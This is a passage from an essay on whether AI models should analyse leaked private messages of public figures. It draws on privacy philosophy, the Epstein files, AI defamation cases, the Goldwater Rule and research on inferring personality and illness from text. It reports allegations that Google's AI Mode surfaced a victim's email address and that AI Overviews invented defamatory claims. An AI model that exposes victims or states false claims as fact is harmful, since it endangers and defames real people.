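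Frederick Schauer goes further in *Can Public Figures Have Private Lives?* (2000). As Devine explains his argument, voters may choose their own standards for judging a candidate, and the right to vote gives them a right to the information those standards require. A voter who believes adulterers make bad ministers can demand to know about adultery, even if most people consider it irrelevant, because the majority is not entitled to choose an individual's standards. Schauer excludes only morally inappropriate standards, such as judging a candidate by sexual orientation or disability, and he does not fully explain how to recognize other inappropriate standards.

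Schauer's argument clearly covers the contract. It might also cover the medication, unless the minister's illness amounts to a disability. It does not cover the brother's marriage, because voters do not elect the brother.

It also does not cover singers or company directors, who do not stand for election. For executives, Respekt's *A Private Affair* proposes a narrower standard, under which the public should judge people in high office or high corporate positions on their performance and ignore irrelevant private acts. One example is John Browne, the former head of BP. The Mail on Sunday and the Daily Mail justified printing a former companion's revelations about him by citing allegations that Browne had let the man use company resources for a private business. BP denied the allegations. If they had been true, shareholders would have had reason to care about the resources, but not about the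 relationship.

Warren and Brandeis made an exception for matters that bear on fitness for office. They thought it wrong to publish that a retiring private person stammers or cannot spell, but acceptable to say so of someone running for Congress. They also insisted that everyone may keep some things from popular curiosity, "whether in public life or not". Illness may be one of them. They report a judge's remark that if one of George III's doctors had kept a diary of the king's illness, no court would have let him print it while the king was alive. The two examples are hard to reconcile, since a king's illness surely affects the public more than a congressman's spelling.

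A more serious objection is that appeals to dignity protect powerful people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Catharine MacKinnon for the feminist criticism that privacy can silence women and cover up abuse. Nagel's comments on Clarence Thomas show why critics worry. In 1991, during Thomas's nomination to the US Supreme Court, Anita Hill testified that he had sexually harassed her while she worked with him. Thomas denied it. Nagel wrote that the alleged conduct was merely crude and offensive, and "completely irrelevant" to holding a position of public trust.

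Mendus (2010), in *Up Close and Personal*, disagrees. She argues that treating sexual matters as private has historically done women great harm. She also thinks that the more power and discretion a post carries, the more the public may ask about its holder's character. She quotes Amy Gutmann and Thompson, who give examples of private conduct that came too close to a public role, including an attorney general's membership in a club that discriminated against black people and women. Mendus's argument is stronger, because Hill was describing how a superior had treated her at work, which is at least partly a question about power. Gardner notes, though, that Nagel does recognize how appeals to privacy have masked "grotesque abuses".

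The people in a set of messages may also want different things. If the aide had complained of bullying, the message calling the aide "useless" would help support the complaint. An assistant that declined to discuss it out of respect for the minister would fail the aide, who is also one of the people in the messages.

### Candor in private

Supporters of declining can reply that the public also loses when officials have no privacy. Devine bases his case on this harm to the public rather than on politicians' individual rights. He argues that officials who fear exposure avoid testing unconventional ideas and cannot admit their mistakes to a colleague or in a diary. Capable people with embarrassing pasts may stay out of politics. He concludes that leaders need strong privacy because so much depends on their judgment, which is nearly the opposite of Thompson's conclusion.

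Elliott worries that everyone is starting to write with future readers in mind. Agnes answered all of her husband's false accusations because she feared silence would look like guilt if they fought over custody. Other political aides presumably learned a similar lesson when Paul Ovenden resigned over messages he had written eight years earlier.

It is hard to say how much leaks reduce candor. Devine offers no measurement because, he says, his argument is about incentives and does not depend on whether politicians act on them. Some candor also has no public value, such as a minister's promise of a contract to a donor. The argument is most convincing for the message about sleep and medication. A minister who is afraid to tell a friend about weeks without sleep may tell nobody and carry on making decisions. But the minister would stay silent mainly because of the leak, and an assistant's refusal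 to discuss it would offer little reassurance.

Mendus adds that the public can have a right to know something and still be unwise to insist on that right. Attention is limited, and she thinks that in the 2010 British election a scandal over politicians' duck houses and moats crowded out debate about the war in Afghanistan. Warren and Brandeis complained in 1890 that printed gossip leads readers to mistake its importance. An assistant makes this mistake easier when it gives the minister's insomnia as much room as the contract.

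### What the view allows

Most people who hold this view would still want an assistant to help with some requests. Of the minister's four messages, it could analyze the one about the contract in full, and even joke about it, because the promise was an official act. It would decline to summarize the messages about the medication and the marriage, explaining that they concern someone's health and another family. It would not repeat the aide's name to a curious stranger. It would also decline to explain what is wrong with the minister psychologically, because that would use a message written to a friend in confidence as evidence against its writer.

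The view also allows plenty of help that does not depend on exposing anyone. A user could ask whether ministers should have to disclose serious illness, or what the law says about awarding contracts before bidding closes. Refusing to help the people in the messages would be perverse, whether it is the aide who wants to draft a complaint or the minister who needs to write a public statement. Historians could also ask for help with letters by people long dead, whose claim to privacy has faded.

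Supporters of this view would protect a celebrity more than a minister. A singer's leaked messages about insomnia are of no use to voters, and no one has a claim to read them under either Schauer's argument or Thompson's. The singer also has the same dignity and need for friends as anyone else. An assistant following this view would probably decline most requests about such messages, unless the messages showed a crime or the abuse of someone in the singer's power.

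The view differs most from an editor's test when the user asks, "What does the last message say?" The test allows a one-sentence answer, while an assistant that declines out of respect would say only that the message concerns another family's private life. This can look fussy when the user has the text on screen. But if the message is in a language the user can't read, or is buried in a large archive, the assistant has a strong reason to decline, because it would be telling a stranger about the separation, possibly before the wife knew.

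## Whether analysis adds harm once messages are public

OpenAI lets its models rework pasted text, reasoning that this adds minimal risk when the user already has it. That reasoning is more convincing for four messages from a minister, which anyone can read in half a minute, than for a large archive. Reading three million pages at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 17 years.

The best test so far is the correspondence of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in federal custody in 2019. Millions of people have read his emails through tools built with AI, with both good and bad results.

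### A copy of Epstein's inbox

Most of Epstein's emails became public through official releases, not leaks. A US House committee published a batch in November 2025. Lee's *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself* puts that batch at 26,000 documents. Congress then passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, and the Justice Department published millions more pages between December 2025 and January 2026. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, puts the total at over 3.5 million documents, 180,000 images and 2,000 videos.

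This evidence is relevant to leaks because search and summaries work the same way on a leaked archive as on an official one. But readers can check an official document against the government's copy, which they usually cannot do with a leak. The public also had an unusually strong reason to read these files, because they concerned the sexual abuse of girls and the powerful people around the abuser.

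The files were already online when most readers found them, but editors told the Reuters Institute that the Justice Department's search page was difficult to use and sometimes nearly incomprehensible. Luke Igel, an AI programmer, and his friend Riley Walz had already built Jmail, a website that displays the emails as though the reader had logged in to Epstein's Gmail account. Building it took them five hours. The Columbia Journalism Review's *You've Got Jmail* (2026) reports that the site drew more than 25 million visitors and 450 million page views in the weeks after the January release. Igel said that documents had made the scandal legible and that he wanted to make it "hyperlegible", so that anyone who had ever used a phone could explore it.

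Jmail's audience is good evidence that a more convenient format can bring private correspondence to many more readers. The size of the increase is unclear, because some of Jmail's visitors would otherwise have used the government's site.

### Finding an obscure line

A remark on page 900,000 of a public archive does little harm or good until somebody finds it. Lee loaded the House documents into Pinpoint, a Google search tool for journalists that recognizes names, places and dates. Filtering for both Epstein and the political strategist Steve Bannon returns 79 documents. Searching for the phrase "dog that hasn't barked" returns a single email, in which Epstein wrote to his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell about Donald Trump.

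A keyword search only works if the reader can guess the right word. Ravin Sampat of the BBC told the Reuters Institute that his reporters did better with words that business leaders use rarely than with obvious ones such as "investment". Semantic search, which The New York Times built for its reporters, instead looks for passages with a similar meaning. An AI assistant gives ordinary users a similar tool. Someone with a minister's inbox could ask whether the minister ever promised a donor anything, and the assistant could find a message about a contract even if it contained neither "donor" nor "promise".

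The public has already benefited from such searching. A BBC listener searched the files for initials, shortened names and places. She found and sent the BBC an email suggesting that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, had shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. Police arrested him on suspicion of misconduct in public office on 19 February 2026, ten days after she described her search on Radio 4.

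The find has not led to a conviction. Reuters' *Ex-prince Andrew search warrants quashed after police accept legal error* (2026) describes an October setback for the police. The News International's *Police unpin 'man in his sixties' statement after Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor secures 'victory'* (2026) reports that police said their investigation was continuing. But the email concerned a public office, and a member of the public found it when teams of professional reporters had not. An assistant that refused to search private correspondence would make such finds rarer.

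The same kind of search can expose victims. Congress had let the Justice Department withhold information that identified them, but the department published some of it by mistake. A survivor known as Jane Doe 1 sued the government and Google in March 2026. In the *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026), her lawyers, Julie Erickson, Elizabeth Kramer and Kevin Osborne, allege that the releases identified about 100 survivors. The exposed details included phone numbers, email addresses, home cities and photographs. Strangers have since called survivors, threatened them and accused them of conspiring with Epstein.

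The claim against Google concerns AI Mode, which searches the web and writes a single answer. The lawyers allege that when someone asked whether Jane Doe 1's name was in the files, AI Mode returned an answer that confirmed it was, cited Jmail among its sources, and displayed her email address as a link that opened a new email to her. AI Mode was still producing such answers weeks after she had asked Google to remove the material. According to the complaint, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about victims in similar tests.

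These are one side's allegations. The Justice Department, Google and xAI, which the survivors added to the suit in June, have asked the court to dismiss it. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports the department's argument that the disclosure was not willful. The survivors filed an amended complaint on 13 November, and the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America* shows no ruling on the merits.

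If the allegations are accurate, they are strong evidence that an AI assistant can add harm even when the text is already public. The email address was among millions of pages, and the government had tried to withdraw it. AI Mode turned it into a link that a stranger could click. But the person asking had not supplied the text, so this is evidence about assistants that search the web, and OpenAI's exception for pasted text would not cover it.

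### Profiles from scattered remarks

An assistant can also add harm by aggregation, which means combining pieces of information that reveal little separately. The US Supreme Court recognized this problem in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), when it held that people have a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even if each entry is public in some courthouse, because few people would collect the entries by hand.

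It is now very easy to collect the published messages that mention a person. The Reuters Institute describes Jikipedia, a companion to Jmail that turns Epstein's emails into searchable dossiers on his associates, and EpsteIn, which compares a user's LinkedIn contacts with the names in the Epstein files. A dossier that gathers twenty emails in which a banker helped Epstein move money is useful, but an entry on someone who turned down one dinner invitation is much less fair, because having an entry at all suggests a relationship. A tool that matches names may also confuse two people with the same name.

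Redaction protects people less than it seems to. According to Erickson, Kramer and Osborne, the government often redacted different details about a survivor in different documents, so readers could identify her by comparing them. The Washington Times (2026) describes this as a task for "persistent readers". An assistant could compare a thousand documents for a user who merely asked whose name was redacted. OpenAI's rule against inferring missing parts of private content is therefore valuable, even though the user has supplied all the documents.

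Suppose the minister's friend had leaked ten years of messages instead of four. The minister never names an illness but mentions a clinic near the office, a tablet that must not be taken with grapefruit, and three canceled trips. Each remark is trivial by itself, but an assistant that lists them together and suggests a diagnosis has added a medical claim that appears in none of the messages and may be wrong.

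Aggregation can reveal just as much about public business. A single friendly message to a donor proves nothing, but a timeline of messages, meetings and contracts could show that the donor's firm won a contract each time the donor and the public figure had dinner. Since the method is the same, whether it does harm depends mostly on whose life the assistant is examining and which part of it.

### How newsrooms limited AI

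Fluent summaries can make errors more convincing. Readers can see that a raw email full of typos is one person's hurried words, but a tidy paragraph drawn from forty emails looks like the result of an investigation, and most readers will not open the emails to check.

The newsrooms that covered the Epstein files used AI because there were too many documents to handle without it. The BBC copied the files into its own database with a custom search system and divided the work among teams covering royalty, business and politics. The Miami Herald, whose reporter Julie K. Brown broke the story in 2018, uploaded documents to Pinpoint and to Everlaw, a program that lawyers use to review evidence. Brown told her colleagues which angles to look for.

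The New York Times went furthest, with its engineers writing tools that copied search results into spreadsheets, scanned all three million pages, labeled documents by subject and extracted text from images, audio and video. But its journalists treated the AI's output as tips because they had found that it could not judge what was newsworthy and tended to invent things, particularly around redactions. A wrong guess about a redacted name could implicate an innocent person or expose a victim.

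The Guardian let reporters choose among AI tools, its own document system (Giant), and the Justice Department's site. George Zornick, an editor there, warned that AI can misread context or overstate someone's connection to Epstein, and said reporters should use it "just as a starting point". They then had to verify what the AI found. He added that anyone who reports a link to Epstein must be very precise about the relationship.

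These accounts come from editors describing their own practice and include no error rates. Still, editors at rival organizations with good lawyers and a strong incentive to publish quickly all left the final judgment to people.

Members of the public also publish AI analyses of the files. The research blog beSpacific's *AI-Powered Epstein Files Research Databases and Data Explorers* quotes a podcast creator who used Claude to make every episode from court documents, emails and government files. The creator said the series had close to 500,000 downloads after two weeks, so a mistake in one episode could have reached a large audience.

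Professional writers can also pass on small errors in confident prose. The Reuters Institute reports 3.5 million documents, but it probably means pages. The survivors' lawyers refer to 3.5 million pages, and a scan quoted by beSpacific found about 1.4 million documents. This mistake harms nobody, but a reader of the well-written original has no reason to suspect it. If a summary similarly changed "named in an email with Epstein" to "associate of Epstein", somebody could lose a job.

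### What an assistant cannot check

An assistant usually cannot tell whether a pasted message is genuine. Kirsten Danis, an investigations editor at The New York Times, told the Reuters Institute that false claims about the files ranged from lines taken out of context to "absolute AI-generated fakes". When Zornick's team sees a striking email on social media, they first look for the original document. An assistant with only a screenshot has no original to compare it with, and a forger can copy the layout of a real email.

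Web search helps when an official copy exists, but an assistant that calls an email fake because it is missing from the official files could be wrong. The scan quoted by beSpacific checked almost every document in the Justice Department's collection between 18 and 20 February 2026 and found that 78,234 of them, or 5.7%, were no longer there. Some removals were presumably meant to protect survivors, because the department had told a judge two weeks earlier that it had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents.

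A genuine message can also mislead if part of the record is missing. *Four Trade Reports, One Forwarded Email and the British Inquiry* (Kravetz, 2026) describes an email from 30 November 2010. An adviser at Buckingham Palace sent Prince Andrew reports on Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Singapore and Vietnam, and about five minutes later an account labeled "The Duke" forwarded them to Epstein. The page that the Justice Department released lists the four reports but does not include them. A reader can see that someone forwarded them but cannot tell what they contained or whether they were confidential, so an assistant should not make claims about either.

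A leaker may leave out messages on purpose. Suppose a minister's friend leaks four messages, including a remark about a contract. The friend may have left out a fifth in which the minister wrote that the remark was a joke. The assistant can say that it has seen only what the friend chose to leak, but it cannot ask the friend for the rest.

An assistant also cannot ask the people in the messages for their account, as editors normally do before publishing an accusation. In the email that Lee found, Epstein told Maxwell that one of his victims had "spent hours at my house" with Trump. Trump has denied any wrongdoing, and Virginia Giuffre, whom the White House identified as that victim, testified in 2016 that she had never seen him take part in the abuse, but the email contains neither statement. "Epstein wrote that she spent hours with Trump" is accurate, whereas "The emails show that she spent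 hours with Trump" treats a convicted sex offender's word as proof. An assistant that summarizes thousands of emails can easily lose this distinction.

Bellingcat, an investigative journalism organization, has rules for volunteers who discuss the Epstein files on its Discord chat server, which has about 40,000 members. They may not speculate or publish people's private details, and they must link every piece of information directly to a source. An assistant could follow some of these rules, for example by citing the message behind each claim. Users could then catch overstatements, but the citations would not reveal whether a message was forged.

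### Defamation suits over AI answers

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. A company therefore cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that its assistant gave the answer privately to a single user.

The first results in American defamation suits over AI answers favored AI companies. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case about a false ChatGPT answer. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that the user knew ChatGPT might make things up. That reasoning protects a company best when its warnings are clear and the user has reason to doubt the answer.

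More recent plaintiffs have got further, at least in the early stages. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue his suit against Google over false accusations of sexual assault against him generated by Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. She called the case "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary precedents at this stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck had also sued Meta over its chatbot but later dropped that case.

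In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a defamation suit against Google proceed. The plaintiff, James Keene, is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, which said no such thing. His amended complaint, filed in October, alleges that the false statements continued long after he told Google about them.

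PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes a case with a more measurable loss. Customers of Wolf River Electric canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, who had never sued it. In January 2026, a federal judge sent a Minnesota suit that appears to be this one back to state court, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026).

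None of these American rulings orders a company to pay damages. Public figures such as the minister must also prove more than private people do. They have to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It is not obvious how to apply that test to a model. A complaint that the company received and ignored may be the best evidence available. Companies probably cannot rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why it does not cover AI-generated text.

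On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich took a stricter approach, holding Google directly liable for an AI Overview that falsely linked publishers to subscription scams and issuing a temporary injunction against the company. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, finds the court's theory of direct liability more remarkable than the falsehood.

 

The court treated the overview as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). It also rejected Google's argument that people can check the sources themselves. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that the overviews contained claims found in no source, and that the court worried victims would otherwise have no remedy.

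Most of these cases concern statements that an AI system apparently invented. Two American lawsuits from June 2026 involve something closer to a summary of leaked messages. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the plaintiffs accuse AI systems of overstating the allegations in real published documents, a common complaint against newspapers. If such claims succeed, an AI company could be liable for a careless summary of a genuine text.

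### The "already public" defense in research

Academic researchers have debated the use of leaked data for longer than AI companies have. In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (2017), Daniel Thomas and colleagues examined more than 20 peer-reviewed papers that used such data. They found that the papers addressed ethical issues inconsistently and sometimes not at all, and that many did not identify the work's possible harms or its benefits.

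Analyzing leaked data can do additional harm even when the data is already public. A stolen list of passwords may be easy to download, but a researcher who matched the passwords to named people would make it more dangerous. Some researchers defend their use of leaked data by saying that it is already public, and others by saying that their work does no additional harm, but the first claim does not establish the second. *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data* (2020), by Anne Boustead and Trey Herr, examines this problem for political scientists. An assistant, like a researcher, should consider what harm its particular use would add to the leak.

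Researchers can often address the concern about added harm by leaving individuals out. A study of leaked passwords, for example, can report how many people chose "123456" without identifying any of them. An assistant can't leave the minister out when the user's question is about the minister, but it can omit the names of the aide, the brother and his wife, which the user rarely needs.

### When the added risk is small

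OpenAI's claim holds for a short text that the user has read, if the assistant keeps to what is in the text. Summarizing the minister's four messages gives the user no new fact about anyone. The claim also holds for most questions about messages that newspapers have widely reported.

The argument that analyzing public messages adds no harm fails when the assistant tells users something they could not realistically have found themselves. Examples include finding a private person's name in a huge archive, working out what a redaction hides, and inferring an illness from ten years of passing remarks. The argument also fails when the assistant presents an unverified message as fact, even if the text is short, because this can give the user a false belief that the message alone might not have created.

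An assistant should still help with large archives, since those are where people most need help. The listener's search and the search for Jane Doe 1 used similar methods on the same files, but the first was about how a trade envoy had used his position, and the second led strangers to a victim's email address. An assistant can usually tell from the question which kind of search a user wants, so it should search freely for what officials did with their power and decline to search for the private details of anyone else.

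## Whether character or illness can be read from private messages

A psychological reading of the minister may be false, and even if it is true, a stranger may have no right to announce it. Psychiatrists have argued about both problems since 1964, when a magazine asked them to judge a presidential candidate they had not examined.

### The poll behind the Goldwater Rule

In July 1964 the Republican Party nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president. Ralph Ginzburg, who published a magazine called Fact, and his managing editor, Warren Boroson, decided to devote an issue to Goldwater's mind. They asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether he was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 571 did not know enough about him to answer, 657 thought he was fit and 1,189 thought he was not. According to Emory University's *Goldwater Rule 'gagging' psychiatrists no longer relevant, analysis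 finds* (2017), Fact declared that "1,189 Psychiatrists Say Goldwater is Psychologically Unfit to be President". Those 1,189 were just under half of the psychiatrists who replied and about a tenth of those asked.

Goldwater sued for libel and won. In *Goldwater v. Ginzburg*, the ruling that upheld the verdict on appeal, Waterman (1969) describes how the editors worked. Before doing any research, Boroson wrote to the labor leader Walter Reuther that the profile would trace Goldwater's belligerence to "deep-seated doubts about his masculinity". He then went through articles and books about Goldwater, marking insults and skipping compliments in the same paragraphs. Ginzburg, whose training was two college psychology courses and some reading, rewrote Boroson's draft to conclude that Goldwater was paranoid.

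The letter to the psychiatrists said that Goldwater had had two nervous breakdowns, a loose phrase that Ginzburg had taken from magazine articles and never checked. Time's *The Couch & the Stump* reported that two out of three respondents were willing to have their names printed, but the court found that 1,749 of the 2,417 replies were unsigned. Ginzburg also rewrote many of the replies he published, cutting remarks that favored Goldwater and adding sentences of his own.

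The jury awarded Goldwater $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages. He had to prove actual malice, the same demanding standard that public figures face in suits over AI answers. The judges wrote that knowledge of a candidate's mental stability is "not only relevant but indeed crucial", because a president controls nuclear weapons. But they objected to how Fact had reached its diagnosis.

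In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) added Section 7.3, now known as the Goldwater Rule, to its code of ethics. The rule, quoted in The Hospitalist's *Goldwater redux*, allows psychiatrists to share their general expertise with the public but bars them from offering a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorization to speak.

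The APA's ethics committee explained in March 2017 that a "professional opinion" can be a comment on someone's behavior, speech or visible emotion, as well as a diagnosis. Critics accused the association of broadening the rule because of President Trump, who had taken office that January. Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* replies that the 1973 text never mentioned diagnosis. That is a fair reading of the text, but after the explanation, a psychiatrist who had avoided naming a disorder and said only that a president's speech seemed disorganized could no longer assume that this was allowed.

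The Goldwater Rule binds only members of the American Psychiatric Association. The American Psychoanalytic Association has no equivalent, and one of its officials said that a member who publicly diagnosed a politician would be "unprofessional and alarming" but would not violate its code, according to Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017). According to MDedge, which defends the rule, it covers only professional, public statements about a particular person. An AI assistant's answer to one user may be about a particular person, but it is not public and does not come from a professional. The rule therefore doesn't apply to AI companies, though the reasons for it may still apply.

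### Examination and consent

Psychiatrists are required to examine a person before giving a diagnosis because they may misdiagnose someone they have never met. They also need the person's authorization, which gives people control over what professionals say about their health, even when the professionals are right.

Accuracy and consent are separate concerns. The minister's own doctor has examined the minister and presumably knows what the medication is for, but may not tell the public without permission. If the minister invited a newspaper columnist to guess at the illness, the columnist would have consent but could easily be wrong.

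More evidence or a better AI model could in principle overcome the objection about accuracy, but not the one about consent.

### The case against the rule

*The Goldwater Rule* (Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam, 2017) calls the rule outdated and its scientific assumptions dubious. *The role of psychiatrists in the age of Trump* (Lilienfeld, 2017) gives the main evidence. Psychiatric interviews rely heavily on what people say about themselves, but reports from those who know them well are often more valid. Interviewers usually cannot tell when someone is trying to make a good impression. Adding an interview can even make an assessment worse when there is already plenty of evidence about the person's behavior. Modern politicians leave a huge record of interviews, speeches and posts, so a psychiatrist may know a good deal about one without meeting them.

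Lilienfeld also thinks a diagnosis can tell voters something that behavior alone does not. His example is narcissistic personality disorder. People with it tend to make good first impressions that fade within months, and they are better at becoming leaders than at leading. The psychiatrist Allen Frances disagrees. He considers a diagnosis a distraction and wants the public to concentrate on a politician's conduct. Lilienfeld and his co-authors conclude that qualified psychologists may sometimes have a "duty to inform" the public.

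In *Questioning the Goldwater Rule* (2018), the psychologist Nick Davis accepts much of their evidence but still supports the rule. He notes that James Parkinson, who first described the disease named after him, saw one of his six cases only from across the street. Davis's objections are mostly about consent and its consequences. He thinks everyone is entitled to privacy about their health, and that public labels add to the stigma of mental illness, which people already lose jobs because of. If a leader seems unfit, he thinks psychologists should give evidence in a legal process, where lawyers for both sides can question them. He also asks where the exception for powerful people would end, since senior civil servants, bankers and some celebrities can do harm too.

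Lilienfeld and his co-authors have the stronger case on accuracy, but their argument depends on abundant evidence from several sources, including people who know the politician well. It therefore supports a psychiatrist with extensive records more than an assistant with four messages. The minister's leaked messages are a single source, and no family member or colleague has described how the minister usually behaves. Lilienfeld himself thinks psychiatrists should be allowed to comment on public figures but that "more often than not" they shouldn't, and that when they do, they should keep close to observable behavior.

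Governments have assessed leaders at a distance for much longer. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer profiled Adolf Hitler for American intelligence and judged suicide the most plausible end for him. Hitler did kill himself, but one correct forecast does not show how often such profiles are accurate. Researchers can seldom check a diagnosis, because the leader would have to agree to an examination. The evidence against the Goldwater Rule therefore comes largely from research on assessment in general rather than from confirmed diagnoses of leaders.

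### How well language models read people

Language models are easier to test than profiles of leaders, because researchers can recruit volunteers and compare a model's ratings of them with results from a questionnaire or clinical interview. Most studies report a correlation, written *r*, which is 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Many measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

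The most favorable evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, in which Aidan Wright, Whitney Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models rate people's Big Five personality traits from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' average ratings agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as ratings by others who know them typically do. The study had more than 160 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*.

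The team then tried to detect signs of mental disorder. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 adults to describe the most significant event of each day in a video of about a minute. Participants recorded an average of about 15 videos each, or roughly 1,800 words. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts for five broad kinds of problem, and the researchers averaged the models' scores.

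These scores correlated at .42 with what the participants reported about themselves over the same days. Earlier research found correlations of .43 to .45 between people's own reports and those of others, such as relatives and clinicians, so the models agreed with the participants about as well as a person who knew them would. But the correlation dropped to .28 when Ringwald and colleagues compared the scores with a questionnaire from the start of the study instead.

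The results also varied by trait. The models' ratings of negative emotion correlated at .54 with clinical interviews, but their ratings of antagonism, which includes hostility and callousness, had no clear relationship with the interviewers' ratings. The participants' own daily reports of antagonism didn't clearly match the interviewers' ratings either, so the models may not be at fault. Still, antagonism is probably what most users have in mind when they ask what is wrong with a politician.

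Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), at Kent State University, got much weaker results from longer texts. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, they used interviews with 555 adults about recent experiences, 518 of whom had complete questionnaires. No correlation between the models' personality ratings and the participants' own exceeded .27. When the researchers gave a model only the first 100 words or so, the correlation for most traits fell below .06, and for extraversion it was negative.

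If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .42 means that when a model rates someone above average, the person's own rating is also above average about 64% of the time. The figure is about 59% at .27 and 52% at .06, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The minister's four messages are probably shorter than 100 words.

Differences in the two teams' methods may explain part of the gap. Ringwald's team averaged several models over many days, while the Kent State team compared a single interview with a questionnaire that has only two questions per trait. Such a short questionnaire is a rough measure, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect judge. Both teams relied heavily on what people reported about themselves, so neither measured personality directly.

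A model's consistency can make it look more accurate than it is. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested GPT-5 mini and again found no correlation above .27. Yet one model gave nearly the same trait scores in three runs, and different models agreed with one another fairly well. A user who asks three assistants about the minister and gets the same answer might reasonably take it as confirmation, but the assistants may all be making the same mistake.

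Language models infer personality better when they are trained to do it. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026) reported correlations as high as .72 for conscientiousness after a model was trained on interviews paired with questionnaire scores and tested on about 100 other people from the same group. Someone who pastes a politician's messages into a general assistant has no such training data, and ordinary prompting still did poorly in the same study.

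Researchers who gave models social media posts got results closer to those of the interviews. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* used two years of Facebook activity and found correlations of only .18 to .31, even after averaging the estimates from Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o over both years and correcting for measurement error in the questionnaire.

### Diagnosing illness from text

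Models have sometimes outperformed professionals at diagnosis. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), a small, in-depth study of personality disorders, compared models with mental health professionals in diagnosing patients from their first-person accounts. It reports that the models achieved higher diagnostic scores but were prone to bias and overconfidence. Those patients described their own lives at length, whereas the minister wrote one line about sleep.

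Text that mentions symptoms but no illness is a better parallel for the minister's message. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a language model to judge whether medical texts indicated a particular diagnosis, and a person checked a sample of its verdicts. In 18 cases the model had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone, and it was right in only 17% of them. The researchers then reviewed all such verdicts by hand and reversed 63% of the 186 about patients' records and 82% of the 1,084 about text that other models had written.

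There is more research on depression. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined 50 studies of spoken and written language. On average, the machine-learning systems classified 80% of people correctly and identified 76% of those with depression. When they labeled someone depressed, they were right 78% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without depression, was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

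The 78% figure would mislead a user who applied it to a minister, because it depends on how many of the people tested were depressed. By the same averages, a system detects 76% of depressed people and has a balanced accuracy of 71%, which means it correctly clears about 66% of everyone else. If it assessed 1,000 officials, 100 of whom were depressed, it would correctly flag 76 and wrongly flag about 306, so only about one in five flagged officials would be depressed. This calculation is rough because the averages come from partly different studies, but false alarms will outnumber correct ones whenever an illness is fairly uncommon and a test is this imprecise.

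### What private messages add

These studies of language models used interviews, diaries, written accounts or Facebook activity, not private messages. Researchers have studied text messages mostly with older methods, such as counting certain words or measuring how often people write.

The results for text messages are mixed. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, a review, found balanced accuracy between about 59% and 81%, and studies disagreed on whether depressed people send more messages or fewer. *Smartphone language features may help identify adverse post-traumatic neuropsychiatric sequelae* looked at what people typed on their phones, typically about 143 words a day, and confirmed two language markers for the severity of depression and one for anxiety. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* compared eight kinds of text from 218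 adults and found no consistent markers of depression or anxiety.

In one study cited in the trial's review of earlier work, people with more symptoms of depression used more negative words and referred to themselves more often, but only in texts to close contacts. The minister's message to a friend may therefore be more revealing than a speech. But people write differently on different platforms, so a method that works on one may fail on another.

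A leak is also a much worse sample than a study's data. Researchers collect everything a volunteer types over a period, or ask everyone the same question, whereas a leaker picks messages because they are damaging. Suppose the minister sent the friend 3,000 messages over five years, most of them cheerful, and the friend leaked four. An assistant that generalizes from those four repeats what Fact did when Boroson marked the insults and skipped the compliments, but unlike Boroson, it doesn't know what was left out.

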